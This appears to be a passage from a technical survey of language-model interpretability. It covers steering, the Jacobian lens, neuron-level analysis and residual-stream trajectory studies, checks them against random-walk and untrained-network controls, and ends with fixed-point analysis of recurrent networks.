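The simplest causal test of a direction is steering, which Zou and colleagues used to make models more honest. The experimenter adds αv to the state at some layer, where v is the direction and α scales it. The prompt, the weights and the earlier computation are identical with and without the addition, so any difference in the output must come from αv. Neuroscientists can seldom make such a clean comparison. Experimenters who disturbed a mouse's frontal cortex with light could not rerun the same trial without the light or choose the exact change in every neuron.

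It is less certain what the result shows about the concept. A small push changes the score of any output word by about α(g · v), where g lists how sensitive the score is to each entry of h, so almost any direction will affect some word. A convincing experiment therefore shows that v has the particular effect expected from its label, that random directions of the same length don't, and that the effect grows with α. Removing the direction is a separate test, because a model may react to a signal that it wouldn't normally use. Very large pushes are also less convincing, because they can produce states that the model never reaches by itself.

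### The Jacobian lens

With all of these methods, researchers first find a direction and then investigate what it does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) reverse the order and use the effects to find the directions. Their Jacobian lens (J-lens) estimates which words a state tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text.

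A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Its entries give the change in each number of the final layer's vector for a small change in each number of the present state. Gurnee and colleagues compute it for a thousand prompts, from every position to every position at or after it, and average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where ℓ is the layer, t the position of the state and t′ the position at which the effect arrives. To read a state they multiply it by J_ℓ and feed the result to the model's own final step, which turns vectors into word scores:

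lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the highest-scoring words are the reading. Each word also has its own direction at each layer, which is the matching row of W_U J_ℓ.

The averaging separates what a state is about from what the model does with it in a particular context. Suppose a push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of four contexts, and raises "eight" by 2 in one context, where the question is about legs, and by 0 in the rest. "Eight" gains more in that one context, but on average "spider" gains 1 and "eight" only 0.5, so the lens reads the direction as "spider". Neuronpedia, a website with tools for inspecting models, shows a real example with a Qwen model. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers without writing any reasoning, and "spiders" ranks first in the lens reading while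 the model is computing its answer.

Older lenses work less well on such hidden steps. The logit lens applies the model's final step directly to an intermediate state, as if J_ℓ changed nothing, and becomes unreliable in early layers. The tuned lens learns a map that best predicts the model's eventual output, so it tends to show the answer instead of the steps before it. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. At a single token midway through the sentence, the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and finally the next piece of the sentence.

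To test the readings causally, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. They then swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the state, leaving the rest unchanged. If the two directions were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a state of (5, 1, 7) would become (1, 5, 7). After the swap, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, the substituted word was among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials, although none of these words had been in the top ten before the swap.

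Some of that success is built in, since the method selects directions for their effect on words, so a second comparison is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues also made concept vectors in a more traditional way, by recording the state after a request such as "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They divided each vector into a part that a few J-lens directions could express and a remainder, and scaled both to the same size. The first part held only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, yet swapping it worked in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. So a direction can distinguish a concept even though most of it has little effect on the behaviour being studied, and a researcher who looked only at how much of the activity each part explains would have picked the wrong one. The remainder may still matter for something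 other than naming the concept.

The J-lens is hard to classify as either a representational or a dynamical method. It defines a direction's meaning by what usually follows from it, whereas tuning defines a neuron's meaning by what makes it fire. It also uses a Jacobian, which dynamical theorists compute to study a network near a fixed point. But the J-lens averages over contexts to obtain a label that holds in general, while a dynamical account has to predict where a particular state will go in a particular context.

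The basic lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of this noise to the lens's averaging of sensitivities across positions, because the sensitivities at some positions are very erratic. Their J++ lens groups similar states, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It found the hidden steps of the models' reasoning more reliably than the basic lens did. Like the basic lens, it uses one linear map per layer, so it gives a state the same reading in every context.

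### The return to single neurons

Researchers who hold the feature view agree that the units are directions with strengths, but they disagree about where to find them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard position, that researchers have to look beyond individual neurons to a learned set of sparse features. Several groups came to doubt this position during 2026.

The neurons in dispute are the hidden units of the MLPs. Unlike the entries of the residual stream, they can't be rotated without changing the model, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Each unit computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. An MLP's output is therefore exactly a weighted sum of fixed directions, which can be found without a second network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,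 Part 2*, treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context activates, and report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features as parts of circuits. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". Their measure m was the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. They ranked the neurons by estimated contribution, kept the top ones, set the rest to their average activity, and computed

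faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged)

If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.8 and the fully averaged model 0, faithfulness is 0.95. A circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for a value near 1, and averaging only those 200 removed nearly all of the preference for the correct verb. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had used the entries of the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions were already summed. Circuits built from those entries needed about a hundred times as many parts.

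In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the original evidence for superposition had been misread. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to produce that evidence. It included a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a car feature into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Re-examination showed that no later neuron does. The messiness of the same model's late layers turned out to depend on its architecture. With newer design changes, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

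For language models, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units, called poles. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are hard to explain. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes much apparent polysemanticity to neurons that start with one meaning and extend it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

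The 90 percent figure is imprecise, as Cammarata says, because it depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one accepts as a single function. Someone who knew only that a neuron responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" might reasonably call it polysemantic. The neuron's history explains why it responds to both, but doesn't make them one concept.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, whose measurements depend less on such judgements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which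 later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others.

Finally, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. A judge model that saw only the description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. This test was fairly easy, because the passages used for contrast were random text, which is seldom close to a neuron's subject. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activity, token by token, with values predicted from the description. For strong activations, which matter most, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired, so the description captures most of what the neuron does in those cases.

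Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron is a clear case of polysemanticity, and an automatic description based on those inputs didn't mention the name.

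Shone and Dunlap read neurons' output vectors with the J-lens and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. Facts were still spread out, since making a model get one wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts. The 1 percent figure is the strongest result for single neurons so far, but the J-lens picks up only content that the model tends to put into words. If a neuron wrote "John" together with grammatical information that has no word of its own, the lens might miss the grammatical information.

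Others soon questioned how far the results reach. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if loss may rise by at most 2.9 percent, Tigges and colleagues' figure. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, too many for anyone to read as an explanation. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, because they explained only a preference between two verb forms, a far smaller task than preserving everything the model predicts.

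The sorting of tokens may also make neurons in a mixture-of-experts model look more selective than they are. An expert receives only the tokens sent to it, so its neurons see fewer kinds of input. In two such models, though not yet in the one Goodfire used, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of by expert, and the neurons looked almost as selective. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues more generally that how clean a network looks depends on the prompts examined. Much of the point of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so clean results on ordinary text may leave out the cases of most interest. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found principal components to be more complete and easier to understand than neurons in AlexNet.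 However, AlexNet is an image network from 2012, so Cammarata's point about old architectures may apply to it.

Much of the disagreement would disappear if superposition occurs in one part of a transformer but not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, and doubts that it occurs among the neurons, where interference would add too much noise. The dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B make this plausible. Each of its 32 MLPs has 14,336 hidden units, which gives 458,752 fixed output vectors in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors can't all be orthogonal, however interpretable each neuron is. Reading the stream would then still require a dictionary or a lens, even if one could read the MLPs neuron by neuron. Attention has no hidden units of this kind, so a complete neuron-based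 account would also need another way to describe attention.

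## The case for trajectories and how it fares in tests

A list of the features active at one layer doesn't show how the model arrived at that state. An attribution graph supplies some of the missing steps, but only for one prompt. Researchers who study trajectories follow the whole state from layer to layer, without naming its parts, and look for regularities that hold over many prompts. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (Sarfati, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model to a gas or a flock of birds, whose large-scale behaviour can be simple although nobody can follow every molecule or bird. If the comparison holds, the state's path could follow simple laws even when nobody can interpret the model's features.

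A complete snapshot of a model's activations at one layer determines what comes next. For example, the vectors at all token positions after layer 10 are enough for the remaining layers to compute the answer. But the snapshot doesn't show the path up to layer 10, and it doesn't provide a description of the later path that is shorter than running the remaining layers. The case for trajectories therefore depends on whether the path has a description that is simpler than the layers and still informative about the computation.

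### One model's path in 64 steps

Fernando and Guitchounts ran Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia passages of 100 to 500 characters from WikiText-2 and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They recorded it before each layer's attention and again before its MLP, so the 32 layers gave 64 states of 4,096 numbers each. For each of the 4,096 entries, they correlated its values in one state with its values in the next across 1,000 passages. The correlations started above 0.8 and rose with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts find this continuity unexpected because nothing in the model's design makes single entries meaningful.

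The state also grew over the layers, with most units starting near zero and increasing in magnitude, usually without changing sign. The velocity, defined as the length of the change h(l+1) − h(l), stayed roughly constant in the early layers and rose fastest in the last third of the model. Mutual information between a unit's successive values, which also captures nonlinear relations, fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations were rising. Fernando and Guitchounts take this drop as a sign that the model reorganises its information there. But the formula they print sums probability densities without multiplying by the size of the grid cells, and such a sum can fall just because the activations spread out.

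They then plotted each unit's activation against its gradient, the rate at which the activation changes from step to step. The units' paths circled 10.7 times on average in this plane, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the steps. They liken the paths to unstable periodic orbits, which are closed loops that nearby paths drift away from. They also trained an autoencoder to compress each whole state into two numbers and rebuild it. In the plane formed by these two numbers, the average path curved at first, then straightened, with longer and longer jumps. Principal component analysis also showed a path that was consistent across passages.

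Their claim of "attractor-like" dynamics comes from an intervention. They gave the model a single line of film dialogue, replaced its state at one layer with a point from a grid on the plane of the first two principal components, and followed the state for the next 12 steps. States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 moved back towards the undisturbed path. Those displaced at layer 0 scattered and often ended far away. Those displaced at layer 31 did even worse, but almost no computation remains after that layer to bring them back. The abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, which is hard to reconcile with the scattering from layer 0.

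One prompt is weak evidence, and the recovery may not come from the state's own dynamics. If the earlier tokens' vectors stayed intact, attention could have copied the lost information back from them. The recovery would then be driven by input, much as signals from a moving arm can produce rotations in motor cortex activity.

### A bundle of paths and its equation

Sarfati and colleagues cut Thoreau's Walden into chunks of 50 tokens and passed between 3,000 and 14,000 of them through GPT-2 medium, an older model with 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. The paths of the chunks' last tokens clustered tightly around a common route.

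They tested how many dimensions matter by keeping only the K strongest directions of the cloud of states after each layer and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. With K = 256, a quarter of the dimensions, the change was about a tenth as large as the difference between predictions for unrelated texts. The strongest directions rotate slightly from layer to layer, so the bundle of trajectories lies on a curved surface, and deleting the same three quarters of the space at every layer wouldn't work.

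Sarfati and colleagues then fitted an equation to the bundle:

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ)

x(t) is the state after layer t, and τ is the number of layers ahead. The columns of R(t) are the main directions of the cloud at layer t. The rule expresses the state in those directions, scales each coordinate by Λ, and rotates the result to align with the main directions of the later cloud. Suppose the cloud's main direction is east with a spread of 4 at one layer, and north-east with a spread of 6 at the next. A state 2 units east should then move to 2 × 6/4 = 3 units north-east.

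The term w covers whatever the rule doesn't predict. In GPT-2 medium, it looked like Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a variance of about 0.64·e^(0.18(t+τ)), which grows by about 20 percent per layer. Sarfati and colleagues used this noise to model the paths as continuous drift plus diffusion, like the motion of a particle in a fluid, and their simulated clouds closely resembled the real ones. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models followed the same pattern, except at the last layer of Mistral and the Llama 3.2 models.

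The agreement is less impressive than it looks because R(t+τ) and Λ come from the real cloud at the layer being predicted. The predicted cloud therefore has the right spread in every direction by construction, even if single states land in the wrong place. Errors for single states are a better test. According to the fitted formula, their variance depends only on the layer being predicted, so predicting layer 24 from layer 23 is no more accurate than predicting it from layer 1. The equation describes how the bundle changes shape but gives little information about where one prompt will go. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that a text's meaning lies in how its path deviates from the common route, but their equation treats much of that deviation as noise.

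### Linear rules and path shapes

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted a rule that does predict single states. Their method looks for the matrix A that comes closest to satisfying

h(l+1) = A h(l)

for all recorded transitions. They fitted a separate A to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, using 100 questions per subject and the same A at every layer. (Whether a transformer's layers really share one rule is a separate question.) The title refers to Koopman theory, which makes a nonlinear system linear by describing it in a larger space of functions. In this case the larger space didn't help. On five subjects, the plain linear rule had an average relative error of 0.19 per layer, and the best nonlinear version 0.64.

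In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the linear rule A explained about 99 percent of the variance in transitions between layers 3 and 33, 73 percent in the last transition, and none in the first. But a residual stream carries most of its content forward unchanged, so Kayal and Dashti also tested the prediction that the next state equals the present one. That prediction had an error of 0.245, and A reduced the error by 22 percent. They define variance explained as 1 minus the squared error, which gives about 0.94 for predicting no change and 0.96 for A, so most of the linear rule's apparent success comes from how little the state changes between layers.

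Kayal and Dashti used the 50 strongest modes of A, the directions along which it acts most simply, as a fingerprint of each subject. For 72 percent of subjects, the most similar fingerprint belonged to a subject in the same broad category, compared with 24 percent by chance. Fingerprints from two halves of a subject's questions matched 97 percent of the time. The fingerprint for machine learning was close to those for econometrics and computer security, which could mean that the model uses a shared kind of quantitative reasoning for all three.

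A simpler explanation is that questions on similar subjects produce similar states. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they didn't compare the fingerprints with static ones, such as the average state for each subject. Their results suggest that static fingerprints might do as well. The score was again 72 percent with all 100 modes, even though together they span little more than the main directions in which the states lie.

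Other researchers measure the shape of the path. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, gave 150 short prompts to three small models and averaged the state over each prompt's tokens. Curvature, which they define as the angle between one layer's step and the next, averaged 0.71 to 0.83 radians for multi-step reasoning prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 for small changes of wording, such as "cat" and "a cat". The states for prompts about the same category, such as animals, moved closer together in the middle and late layers. The states for the two meanings of a word such as "bank" moved apart from about a fifth of the way through the network and ended roughly five times as far apart as they began.

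These numbers are weaker evidence than those from the other studies. One figure caption refers to a ratio "in mock data", and the separations reported for GPT-2, 0.11 at the start and 0.67 at the end, give a ratio of 6.1, not the stated 5.6. The prompt families also differ in more than how much reasoning they require.

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, tracked GPT-2 medium over 256 generated tokens. They combined two measures from brain research, long-range correlation and changes in synchrony, into an index. The index was higher when the model worked through explanations than when it repeated a word or sampled its words almost at random. But the index rises as the correlations approach a value typical of waking human brains, and nobody knows whether that value means anything for a transformer. Each condition also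 had only 15 trials, some of which reused the same prompts.

### The same measurements on a random walk

A path can look orderly without any organised computation behind it. Suppose each layer adds a random vector of fixed length, unrelated to the others. After l steps, the state's length is about √l times the length of one step, and its correlation with the next state is √(l/(l+1)), which is 0.71 after one step and 0.95 after ten. Random steps alone should therefore produce growing activations and high correlations that rise with depth. Predicting that each state will equal the previous one also works well. For a 36-step walk that starts one step from the origin, this prediction has an average relative error of 0.27, close to the 0.245 in Qwen2.5-3B.

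Principal component analysis makes such a walk look simple. When the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, component k follows a cosine with k half-cycles, cos(πkt/T), where t is the step and T the total number of steps. Its share of the variance is

6/(π²k²)

A random walk is a running sum of its steps, and summing weakens fast oscillations more than slow ones. A pattern with k half-cycles keeps an amplitude proportional to 1/k, so its variance is proportional to 1/k². Multiplying by 6/π² makes the shares add up to 1. The first principal component therefore holds 61 percent of the variance, the second 15 percent and the third 7 percent, however many thousand dimensions the space has. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, which looks like a smooth turn.

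This agrees with *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018). The paper proves that, for long random walks in many dimensions, the first few principal components hold most of the variance and the projections onto them are Lissajous curves, the figures drawn by combining two oscillations. It also applies the analysis to the weights of ResNet-50, an image model, during training, and finds that the shares of variance resemble those of a random walk with drift. Training isn't aimless, so matching a random walk doesn't prove that a process is random, but it does mean that we can't tell from the variance shares what is particular about the process.

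In neuroscience, Dyer and Kording (2023) give a similar warning in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. They discuss work by Shinn (2023) on how principal component analysis can mislead, because the simple pattern it finds may not be the right explanation of the data.

The shape of the curved path in Llama 3.1 8B therefore isn't evidence of organised dynamics by itself. The paths' consistency across passages is more informative. If each passage took its own random walk, the paths would spread out in different directions, and pooling them wouldn't produce a common curve or a tight bundle, so the passages must share part of what the layers add. This may not show much organisation, since a layer that added the same vector to every state would also produce a common route. When Sarfati and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium random tokens instead of sentences, the paths clustered around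 a similar route, although a linear classifier could still separate them from the paths of real text at every layer.

The rotations of single units do worst against this null model. A value plotted against its own slope has to turn clockwise, because it rises whenever the slope is positive and falls whenever the slope is negative. How often it turns can be worked out for a random walk. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ be successive independent Gaussian steps of one unit, and let the slope at each point come from the points on either side. The path's direction in the plane is then

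(s₂, (s₃ − s₁)/2), followed by (s₃, (s₄ − s₂)/2)

The shared steps s₂ and s₃ tend to turn the second direction clockwise from the first. The average turn over all possible steps is 1/(4√2) of a circle, or about 0.18. A path of 64 states has 62 such turns, which add up to about 11 rotations. Llama's units made 10.7. The shuffled control does not capture this effect because it apparently separated values from their slopes, which removed the turning. The rotations follow from how one plots the data, as do the circles that jPCA produces from firing sequences.

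The perturbation test holds up better against the random-walk explanation. In a random walk, a displaced state stays displaced because the steps don't depend on where it is, so the walk can't explain why states returned from the middle layers. It also doesn't explain the curvatures that Pandey and colleagues report. Random steps in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, which would give about 1.57 radians for every kind of prompt. The smaller angles they report imply that successive layers move the state in related directions. A random walk doesn't explain the 256 dimensions of Sarfati and colleagues either, because these describe how different prompts vary at one layer, and independent walks would spread over all 1,024.

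### Networks that have learned nothing

A random walk lacks the architecture of a transformer, so a further control is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this as a routine check. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the usual statistics, found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper gives a similar example from AI, in which a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the states of a language model with random weights.

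It also proposes more specific controls. Resetting only one block of layers tests whether the finding depends on those layers, and shuffling the labels tests whether a classifier has found anything real. Rotating the state space at random would be a good test of Fernando and Guitchounts's claims about units. A rotation preserves path lengths and angles but turns each unit into a mixture of the old ones. If the mixtures were just as continuous and turned just as often, the findings wouldn't be specific to units. These tests take little compute, and 20 random versions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

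Two of the trajectory studies included untrained networks. In GPT-2 medium with random weights, the states followed straight, nearly parallel paths. Their deviations from the linear rule were far from Gaussian and didn't grow exponentially. When Sarfati and colleagues reset only layers 13 to 24, the paths stopped at the first untrained layer and drifted there. In Pandey and colleagues' untrained models, the difference in curvature between kinds of prompt fell below 0.05 radians.

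| Reported result | Random walk | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Successive states correlate, more so with depth | Same result | Not tested |
| Units rotate 10.7 times | About 11 times | Not tested |
| The path curves in two components | Same result | Straight paths in GPT-2 medium |
| Displaced states return from middle layers | No return | Not tested |
| Prompts form a bundle | No bundle if the walks are independent | Nearly parallel paths |
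| Gaussian deviations grow exponentially | Growth in proportion to the number of steps | Neither Gaussian nor exponential |
| Paths curve more for reasoning prompts | No difference | Almost no difference |

Passing this control shows that a result depends on training, but not that it explains what the model computes. Random weights may be too small to move the state far, so a trained network's path could look different only because its steps are larger. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such tests "a low bar" for a more basic reason, which is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same recordings equally well. Ruling out a random network doesn't show which of them is right.

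### Movement or position

If a path is more informative than the states along it, a detector that uses the changes between states should outperform one that uses the states themselves. *Truth as a Trajectory* trained a detector to tell right answers from wrong ones in Llama 3.1 8B. The model processes a question and one candidate answer. For every token and layer, the method records the displacement h(l+1) − h(l), then joins all these vectors into one sequence. An LSTM, a small recurrent network, uses this sequence to score the answer. The baseline is a linear probe on the middle layer's state at the answer's last token.

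Subtracting one layer from the next removes whatever stays the same, such as much of the token's identity. This is meant to make the detector rely less on particular words and work better on new data. The experiment used nine sets of questions on science, common sense and reading comprehension. Each detector was trained on one set and tested on the other eight. The displacement detector did better on average for all eight training sets tried, by between 0.8 and 11.7 percentage points. Simpler summaries of the path, such as its velocity and curvature, predicted correctness too inconsistently to be useful.

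For three of the training sets, the paper also compares an LSTM that receives displacements with the same kind of LSTM that receives positions, and with a network that receives the displacements without their order. The table gives the average accuracy on the other eight sets.

| Trained on | Linear probe | Displacements, no order | Displacements in order | Positions in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
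| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 73.2 | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 69.9 |

The order of the steps helps by 4 to 6 points. Displacements have no consistent advantage over positions. Positions score 4 points higher in the first row, about the same in the second, and 7 points lower in the third. This isn't surprising, because the subtraction loses only each token's starting vector, and adding the displacements to that vector recovers every later position. Much of the gain over the probe must come from reading many states with a more powerful classifier. Using the probe's best layer, which varied between training sets, would have narrowed the gap by only 1 to 2 points.

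One result inflates the average for ARC-Challenge. A detector trained on its science questions scored 96.9 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, although a detector trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1. Without BoolQ, the detector's advantage over the probe shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2. The detector also isn't always more accurate than the model itself. Llama answered 75.7 percent of questions correctly across the nine sets when given a few worked examples in the prompt, and the detector exceeded that score with three of the eight training sets.

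*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) argues that movement "under-determines the computation", because the same displacement can mean different things in different places. It keeps the displacement detector and adds two restricted readings of position. One assigns the state at the last token of the answer to one of 128 learned regions. The other records the state's direction, but not its length, at six middle layers. These restrictions are meant to exclude the answer's wording, which is easier to recover from full positions than from displacements.

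The new detector again learned from one set of questions at a time. The table gives the average percentage of questions in the other sets for which each method ranked the right answer first. The model was again Llama 3.1 8B. This time, the linear probe could use whichever layer did best on validation data.

| Trained on | Linear probe | Movement only | Movement and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
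| ARC-Easy | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Social IQa | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

Adding position raises the score in every row by 7 to 12 points. A movement detector four times as wide still scored lower, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. The movement detector also does much worse here than in the original paper. Trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, it scored 62.2 percent, compared with 82.2 in the original paper and 69.0 for the probe here. The two papers share most of their test sets, but the probe's layer is chosen differently and answers may be scored differently, so only scores within the same table can safely be compared.

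Every version in the main ablation included movement. Adding position improved the results, but the ablation doesn't measure how much movement adds to position alone. A further analysis found that each of the three readings identified some right answers that the other two missed, so movement does seem to contribute something. Neither paper's main comparisons include an untrained network or an intervention, so a detector might succeed by using information that the model itself never uses.

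These results are a problem for the idea that the signal is in movement alone, but not for a dynamical account, which includes both position and movement. In dx/dt = f(x) + u(t), as in a transformer's layers, the change depends on the position, so the change alone is generally not enough to predict what happens next.

The combined detector also did better than the other two on questions of fact, without any training on them. In the FACTOR tests, a model must pick a true completion over versions with one altered fact. The detector chose correctly in 51.9, 58.2 and 69.5 percent of cases on the three sets, 12.5 to 18.7 points more than the movement detector. But picking the completion to which Llama gave the highest probability was more accurate, at 57.9, 72.3 and 74.6 percent.

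## Does a transformer have a law of motion?

Measuring a model's path shows where its state goes. A law of motion would also have to generate that path. Such a law is most useful when it is short and generates many paths. A pendulum's law takes one line and covers every swing. In the two-neuron example, a single number, w, produced the paths of both movements. Recurrent networks have such a law by design, because they apply the same weights at every step. An ordinary transformer uses different weights at each layer, though some newer models run the same few layers repeatedly.

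### Finding the fixed points of a recurrent network

Nobody can draw the field of arrows for a network with a thousand units, but one can search for the places where the arrows vanish. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, write the rule as dx/dt = F(x) and define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state. Since q is zero only at a fixed point, one can start from many states that the network visits and adjust each of them until q stops falling. Simply running the network would find the attractors, but it would miss the saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others.

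A system with two variables shows what to do with the points once one has them:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

Both rates are zero at (0, 0), (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Near each point, the linear rule dδ/dt = Jδ is a good approximation, where δ is the displacement from the point and J is the Jacobian, the table of sensitivities. At (0, 0), J has the rows (0, 1) and (0.5, −1). Its eigenvalues, 0.37 and −1.37, are the growth rates of displacements along two particular directions. Displacements grow along one direction and shrink along the other, so (0, 0) is a saddle. At the other two points both eigenvalues are −1, so these are attractors. The system therefore has two possible stable outcomes, and the saddle lies on the boundary between the starting points that lead to each.

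Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold the sign of the latest pulse. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of signs, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To test whether the network uses its saddles, the researchers varied the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle, until it crossed to the new memory. This arrangement emerged from training, and the fixed points and their eigenvalues explain how the network stores and changes the three bits.

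### The line attractor in sentiment classifiers

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the method to language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). They trained four kinds of recurrent network to judge whether a review is positive or negative. Each network reads one word at a time and updates its state by h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)), where x(t) is the current word. With the input set to zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points. These lay along a curve that ran in the direction from which the network's output is read.

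Near any of these points the rule is approximately

Δh(t) = J_rec Δh(t−1) + J_inp x(t)

where Δh is the distance from the fixed point, J_rec gives the effect of the previous state and J_inp the effect of the word. In a step-by-step system like this one, a displacement along a mode (a direction on which J_rec acts by simple scaling) is multiplied by that mode's eigenvalue λ at every word. It fades with a time constant of |1/ln|λ|| words. The slowest mode lasted about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average Yelp review has about 175. A push from the first word would therefore keep 84 percent of its size to the end of an average review in the slowest mode, but only 17 percent in the next two.

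The slowest mode also pointed along the curve. Positive words pushed the state one way along the curve, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. Suppose "great" moves the state by 0.5 and "mediocre" by −0.4. A review containing both words leaves the state at about 0.1, whichever word comes first. The state's position on the curve represents the verdict so far, and the dynamics preserve that verdict until the next informative word. Since the researchers had access to every unit and the exact update function, they avoided the error that Qian and colleagues found in models fitted to partial recordings.

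The line attractor computes something close to a count of positive and negative words, which a much simpler classifier can also do. On Yelp reviews, a classifier that ignores word order was right 93.4 percent of the time, compared with 95.1 and 95.8 percent for two of the recurrent networks. On IMDB film reviews, it beat all four recurrent networks. The mechanism therefore accounts for most of the networks' accuracy, but probably not for how they handle phrases such as "not bad". The linear rule was also off by about 10 percent at each step, and the errors accumulated, so applying it repeatedly through a whole review gave much worse classifications than the real network.

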